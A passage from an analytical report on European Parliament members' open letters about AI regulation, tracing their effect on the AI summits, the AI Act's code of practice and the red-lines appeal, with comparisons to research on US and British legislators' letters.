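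The MEPs had wanted a preliminary set of principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. At Bletchley, governments agreed to promote AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The first three adjectives are also in the MEPs' pledge, but this is weak evidence of the letter's influence, since "human-centric" and "trustworthy" were already standard terms in EU policy. The letter had not asked for the more practical results, which were the first AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) and a plan for a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of these models.

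In her speech, von der Leyen proposed four parts of an international system: independent scientists able to evaluate AI, accepted testing standards, reporting of serious incidents, and alerts from trusted experts. The AI Act now has a version of each, though only for the EU.

Nothing in the British announcement suggests that the MEPs' letter influenced the decision to hold the summit. The government credited recent discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, and referred to a warning from experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The government may not have listed every influence, so the letter could still have played a part, but the events it mentioned are enough to explain the decision.

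### After Bletchley

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was again mainly about safety. Ten countries and the EU pledged to set up safety institutes and connect them in a network. China attended but did not join the pledge, although two Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron widened the agenda to jobs, culture, energy and investment. Sixty participants signed a final statement that, according to Torchio, contained no substantial commitments on safety. Britain and the United States, whose president the MEPs had asked in 2023 to help convene a global summit, refused to sign it. The American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN.

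The series continued with the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in 2026. There, Virkkunen announced four weeks of events on developing and using AI in Europe, according to the European Commission's *European AI Innovation Month*.

Leaders continued to seek common rules in other forums. Von der Leyen appealed for cooperation between the EU and the United States at the G7 in June 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The summits had produced declarations and institutes by then, but no such framework.

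### The appeals to companies and countries

The letter gave no way to judge whether its last two requests, for restraint from governments and responsibility from companies, had been met. China signed a general commitment to responsible AI at Bletchley, which is weak evidence of restraint. By 2025, the two governments refusing a common statement were both democracies.

Tudorache, one of the letter's lead signatories, soon made clear that appealing to companies was not enough. He visited Washington in September 2023, after the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI developers, and told Axios that these were a good start but "will not suffice", because they relied on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass". He cited the EU's experience with social media, where lawmakers had first trusted a code of conduct on misinformation and concluded six or seven years later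 that voluntary compliance achieved nothing.

His criticism also applies to the letter's own request that companies "strive for" more responsibility. The AI Act later made parts of that request mandatory, including safety testing and incident reporting. In 2026, the AI Office found the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate and resorted to formal requests, which supports his point.

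| Pledge or request | Who could grant it | What happened | Evidence of the letter's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for foundation models | Parliament and the Council | Binding rules in the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Weak; the main ideas date from March 2023 |
| A global summit on principles | Von der Leyen and Biden | Britain convened one in November 2023; 28 countries agreed to a declaration | None in the British announcement |
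| A summit agenda from the TTC | Senior EU and US officials | No agenda; work on generative AI and a voluntary code | None in the joint statement |
| A role for Parliament and Congress | The TTC and the summit's host | No role in the joint statement or the British announcement | None in either document |
| Reflection by democracies, restraint by other countries | National governments | Declarations at Bletchley and Seoul; US and British refusal in Paris | No direct evidence |
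| More responsibility from companies | AI developers | Voluntary codes, then legal duties | Indirect at most, through the pledge |

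## Later letters by the same legislators and what such letters can do

Von der Leyen and Biden did not convene the summit requested in the April 2023 letter. Several of the letter's signatories continued to write open letters about AI. As MEPs, they also had formal tools, some of which oblige the Commission to respond.

### A letter, a resolution and a written question

An MEP who wants an answer can submit a written question, to which the Commission must reply under Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. But the European Parliament (2025) limits each question to 200 words and to matters within the addressee's powers. The April 2023 letter was about three times that length, and MEPs could not have put a written question to Biden.

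An oral question puts more pressure on the Commission, which must answer in the chamber. The European Parliament's rules also let MEPs follow up with a vote on a resolution. A "major interpellation" is a weightier written question. If it isn't answered within six weeks, whoever submitted it can ask for a place on Parliament's agenda, but a political group can submit only one a month.

A resolution expresses the view of the whole Parliament, so its supporters need a majority. On 12 November 2026 MEPs adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Among other things, they called for an international agreement. If the twelve signatories of 2023 had sought a resolution calling for their summit, they would have had to win a similar vote, and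 other MEPs could have amended the text.

| | Open letter | Resolution | Written question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view it expresses | The signatories' | Parliament's | The questioner's |
| Approval | None | Majority vote | None, if it meets the criteria |
| Length | Any | Any | Up to 200 words |
| Possible addressees | Anyone | Anyone | EU institutions |
| Duty to reply | None | Only if Parliament requests a bill | The Commission must answer |

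The European Parliament's rules of procedure (2025) have headings for questions and for motions for resolutions, but none for members' letters. MEPs can therefore publish a letter with colleagues from any party as soon as they agree on the wording, and the addressee is free to ignore it.

British MPs also seem to value this freedom. They have long recorded their opinions by signing early day motions, which the House of Commons rarely debates. Each motion must be a single sentence of less than 250 words. *New to TheyWorkForYou* (2025), by the civic technology group mySociety, reports that signatures have fallen from 33,000 to 15,000 since 2015 and that some of this activity has moved to open letters on social media. A letter gives MPs room to cite a government's earlier promises, which helps when they want their own party's government to change course. But MPs often post letters as screenshots,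 which are hard to search and hard for latecomers to sign.

### Two letters about the code of practice

After the AI Act became law, its negotiators turned to the code of practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way.

In July 2024 a group of MEPs including Benifei objected to the Commission's plan to involve only model providers at first. They feared that dominant companies would define the rules "on their own terms", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They asked the AI Office to include civil society, academics and a wider range of companies.

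ANSA reported this on 11 July. On 30 July the European Commission opened a consultation to all these groups and invited them to apply to help draft the code, according to its *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Thirteen independent experts eventually wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

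The MEPs got the wide invitation they asked for, but their request may not have been the reason. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) bases the invitation on Article 56 of the AI Act. The MEPs had complained only about whom the Commission would involve "initially", so the Commission may have planned to admit the others later. Nineteen days is also a short time to prepare a consultation from nothing.

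The March 2025 letter to Virkkunen was more confrontational. Its eight signatories were Benifei, six former shadow rapporteurs and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for the Council as a Spanish minister. All but Artigas had signed the April 2023 letter. Tudorache and the two ECR signatories of 2023 did not sign again. *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives the letter's date as 25 March.

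They objected to the third draft of the code. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) describes how the drafts changed. In the first, the drafters treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk that providers of the most advanced models had to assess. In the second, they replaced it with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. In the third, the drafters moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration", which providers could ignore.

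The signatories replied that this "was never the intention" of the deal they had negotiated. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models the rules cover with the risks that those models' providers must assess. They also cited EU Court of Justice rulings that only legislators may set the essential rules of a law. The drafters had some grounds to disagree, because the Act also describes a systemic risk as specific to models' "high-impact capabilities", and much weaker models can also discriminate.

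Benifei and other former negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, and afterwards he told Meyer that he saw "space for improvement". The Commission said it would reply in due course and would not take a position on approving the code until it had the final draft.

Campaigners made the same complaint to Virkkunen in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protesting that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Benifei had also said in committee on 17 February that the second draft lacked mandatory assessments for fundamental rights, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter* (2025). Any improvement in the final code could have come from the letter, the meeting, the campaigners or all of them.

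The negotiators had mixed views of that code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes Benifei's claim that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But she also reports that Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and the Irish liberal MEP Michael McNamara accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes. Voss wrote that the group still thought the code narrowed the Act.

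On 16 July Benifei and McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They also urged every provider to sign it (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, 2025). By then the text was final, and they probably had more to gain from getting companies to sign it than from continuing to attack it. The negotiators' statements suggest that the final code protected fundamental rights better than the third draft did, though less fully than they thought the Act required. Benifei's account of the gains warrants some caution because he had an interest in claiming a success.

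### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025 Benifei and Lagodinsky joined more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, in calling on governments to set binding international "red lines" for AI. The organisers launched the call at the United Nations General Assembly. They wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 and an independent body to implement it, according to Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*. They left the list of red lines open, but suggested prohibiting AI systems from launching nuclear attacks, conducting mass surveillance or impersonating humans.

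The request resembles the 2023 call for a global summit but adds a deadline and a demand for binding rules. Within days, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In late November 2026, weeks before the deadline, Guterres was still appealing for a global framework.

### Research on legislators' letters

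Members of the US Congress write to government agencies constantly, and several political scientists have used the agencies' records to study why. For *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (2018), Lowande collected the correspondence logs of 16 agencies, which contain about 50,000 contacts from 2007 to 2011 (Lowande, *Who polices the administrative state?*, LegBranch, 2018). Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush during this period, and new appointees moved some agencies further left than others, so Lowande could test whether members wrote more often to agencies that had moved away from their own views.

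A member of the US Congress had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency in each two-year term, and a typical increase in ideological distance from the agency barely changed that chance. Members wrote more if they sat on the committee overseeing the agency or had local interests at stake.

Lowande and a colleague got a different result from members' comments on 35 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2007 and 2017. On any one rule, the average member had a 5% chance of sending a substantive comment, according to Brookings' *Member comments*. The members most opposed to a proposal were nearly 60% more likely than average to write. Lowande suspects that legislators are less partisan when few people are watching. That could explain the difference, though the agencies and the kinds of letter also differed. If he is right, a public letter that rival parties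 sign, as in April 2023 and March 2025, is more informative to its addressee than one from a single party.

These two studies measure who writes, but not whether writing works. In *Legislators as Lobbyists*, Ritchie and You (2019) compared legislators' contacts with the US Department of Labor to its decisions on trade and redistributive policies. The department was more likely to reverse a decision when legislators asked it to. This is direct evidence that such requests can succeed, but it comes from one department, and legislators may write mainly about decisions they think they can change. Ritchie later obtained records of more than 100,000 contacts for a book on what she calls backdoor lawmaking, according to Ohio State News. She found that legislators used informal requests to seek specific changes that they often could not have passed as laws. Congress controls the agencies' budgets,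 while a handful of MEPs have no comparable power over the Commission.

British early day motions are closer to open letters, because MPs sign them publicly. Holden Bates (2026) counts 50,849 motions from 1989 to 2019, with an average of 38.7 signatures, although the most common number was one. MPs often signed across party lines. The most popular motion, with 503 signatures, urged India and Pakistan to resolve their differences peacefully, so it too appealed to governments that had no obligation to reply to the signatories.

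*Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons* (Kellermann, 2013) found that MPs in competitive seats introduced more motions than those in safer ones, and that MPs who sponsored more did better at elections. The association does not show that the motions won votes, but it suggests that MPs write them partly for constituents. The political scientist Philip Cowley argues in PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* that the pattern across many motions is informative, even though a single motion can be noise.

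Some MPs refuse to sign early day motions (EDMs). Derek Twigg tells constituents in *Why I don’t sign EDMs* that the motions "have no effect" and that writing personally to a minister is more useful. The British studies don't show whether he is right, because they examine MPs' behaviour rather than the government's response.

### When a request succeeds

The MEPs' letters offer a rough test of three explanations for why a letter succeeds: the addressee can grant the request, the signatories control something the addressee wants, and the request is specific enough to check whether it was met.

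| Request | Could the addressees grant it? | Did the signatories have leverage? | Could anyone check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit and TTC agenda, 2023 | Yes, if both sides agreed | Over the Commission, through the AI Act; not over Biden | Yes | Britain held a summit; no TTC agenda |
| More responsibility from companies, 2023 | Yes | Yes, through the AI Act | No | No clear measure |
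| Wider drafting group, 2024 | Yes | Little | Yes | Granted within weeks |
| Mandatory risk assessment, 2025 | Partly; experts wrote the code, but the Commission could reject it | Some; changes to the Act need Parliament's vote | Yes | Partial gains |
| Red lines, 2025 | Only by agreement among many governments | No | The deadline, but not the list | No agreement by late November 2026 |

The addressee's ability to act best fits the pattern of which letters succeeded. The AI Office could open the drafting by itself, and the MEPs got what they asked for within weeks. But that ability doesn't guarantee success, since von der Leyen and Biden could also have called a summit together.

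Leverage explains less of what the letters achieved. The signatories had the most leverage in April 2023, when the Commission needed Parliament to pass the AI Act, yet they got little from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen or President Biden. However, they never threatened to withhold their votes on the Act unless a summit was held, and doing so would have put their own law at risk.

A specific request makes it easier to tell whether legislators got what they asked for, but does not necessarily improve their chances of getting it. Anyone could see that the Luleå meeting had produced no summit agenda, and the officials there faced no visible consequences. Vague requests also distort any count of how often requests succeed, since nobody can show that they failed.

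Timing may matter as well. According to the Brookings article, agencies resist major changes once they have drafted a proposal. The MEPs had more success with their July 2024 letter, sent before the drafting began, than with their March 2025 letter, sent when the third draft was out. MEPs also made an early request before the Commission presented the AI Act in April 2021. They asked it to allow for bans on some uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights*, and the bill included some bans. In both early cases, though, the Commission may already have been planning to do what the MEPs wanted, and there are too few letters to tell whether timing made the difference.

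### Taking a position

The number of granted requests is a good measure of success only if the signatories mainly wanted their requests granted. They may instead have wanted to take a public position or put a subject on the agenda. Kellermann's results support this view of British MPs, and parts of the April 2023 letter make more sense if its signatories had the same aims. The letter's appeal to non-democratic countries had little chance of changing their policy. But even without a reply, the letter as a whole showed governments and companies, before the trilogues had begun, that five political groups wanted rules for foundation models.

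The objection is fair, but people could use it to excuse almost any failure. After the UN Secretary-General and a majority of MEPs called for international agreements in November 2026, a signatory of the 2023 letter could claim to have helped set that agenda, but so could thousands of others who had signed appeals about AI. A better test is whether officials or journalists took up a proposal from a letter that they had not already been discussing. The request for a summit partly passes this test. Reuters led with it, but the British government did not mention the letter when it announced its own summit.

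Publicity and persuasion can also work together. LegBranch notes that US congressional offices sometimes send their letters to journalists to get an agency's attention. In March 2025 the AI Act's negotiators put their complaint to the AI Office's experts in person on the day they sent the letter, and the Financial Times reported it. The press coverage made the Commission comment publicly on its plans for the code, and the meeting led Benifei to think the drafters would change the code.
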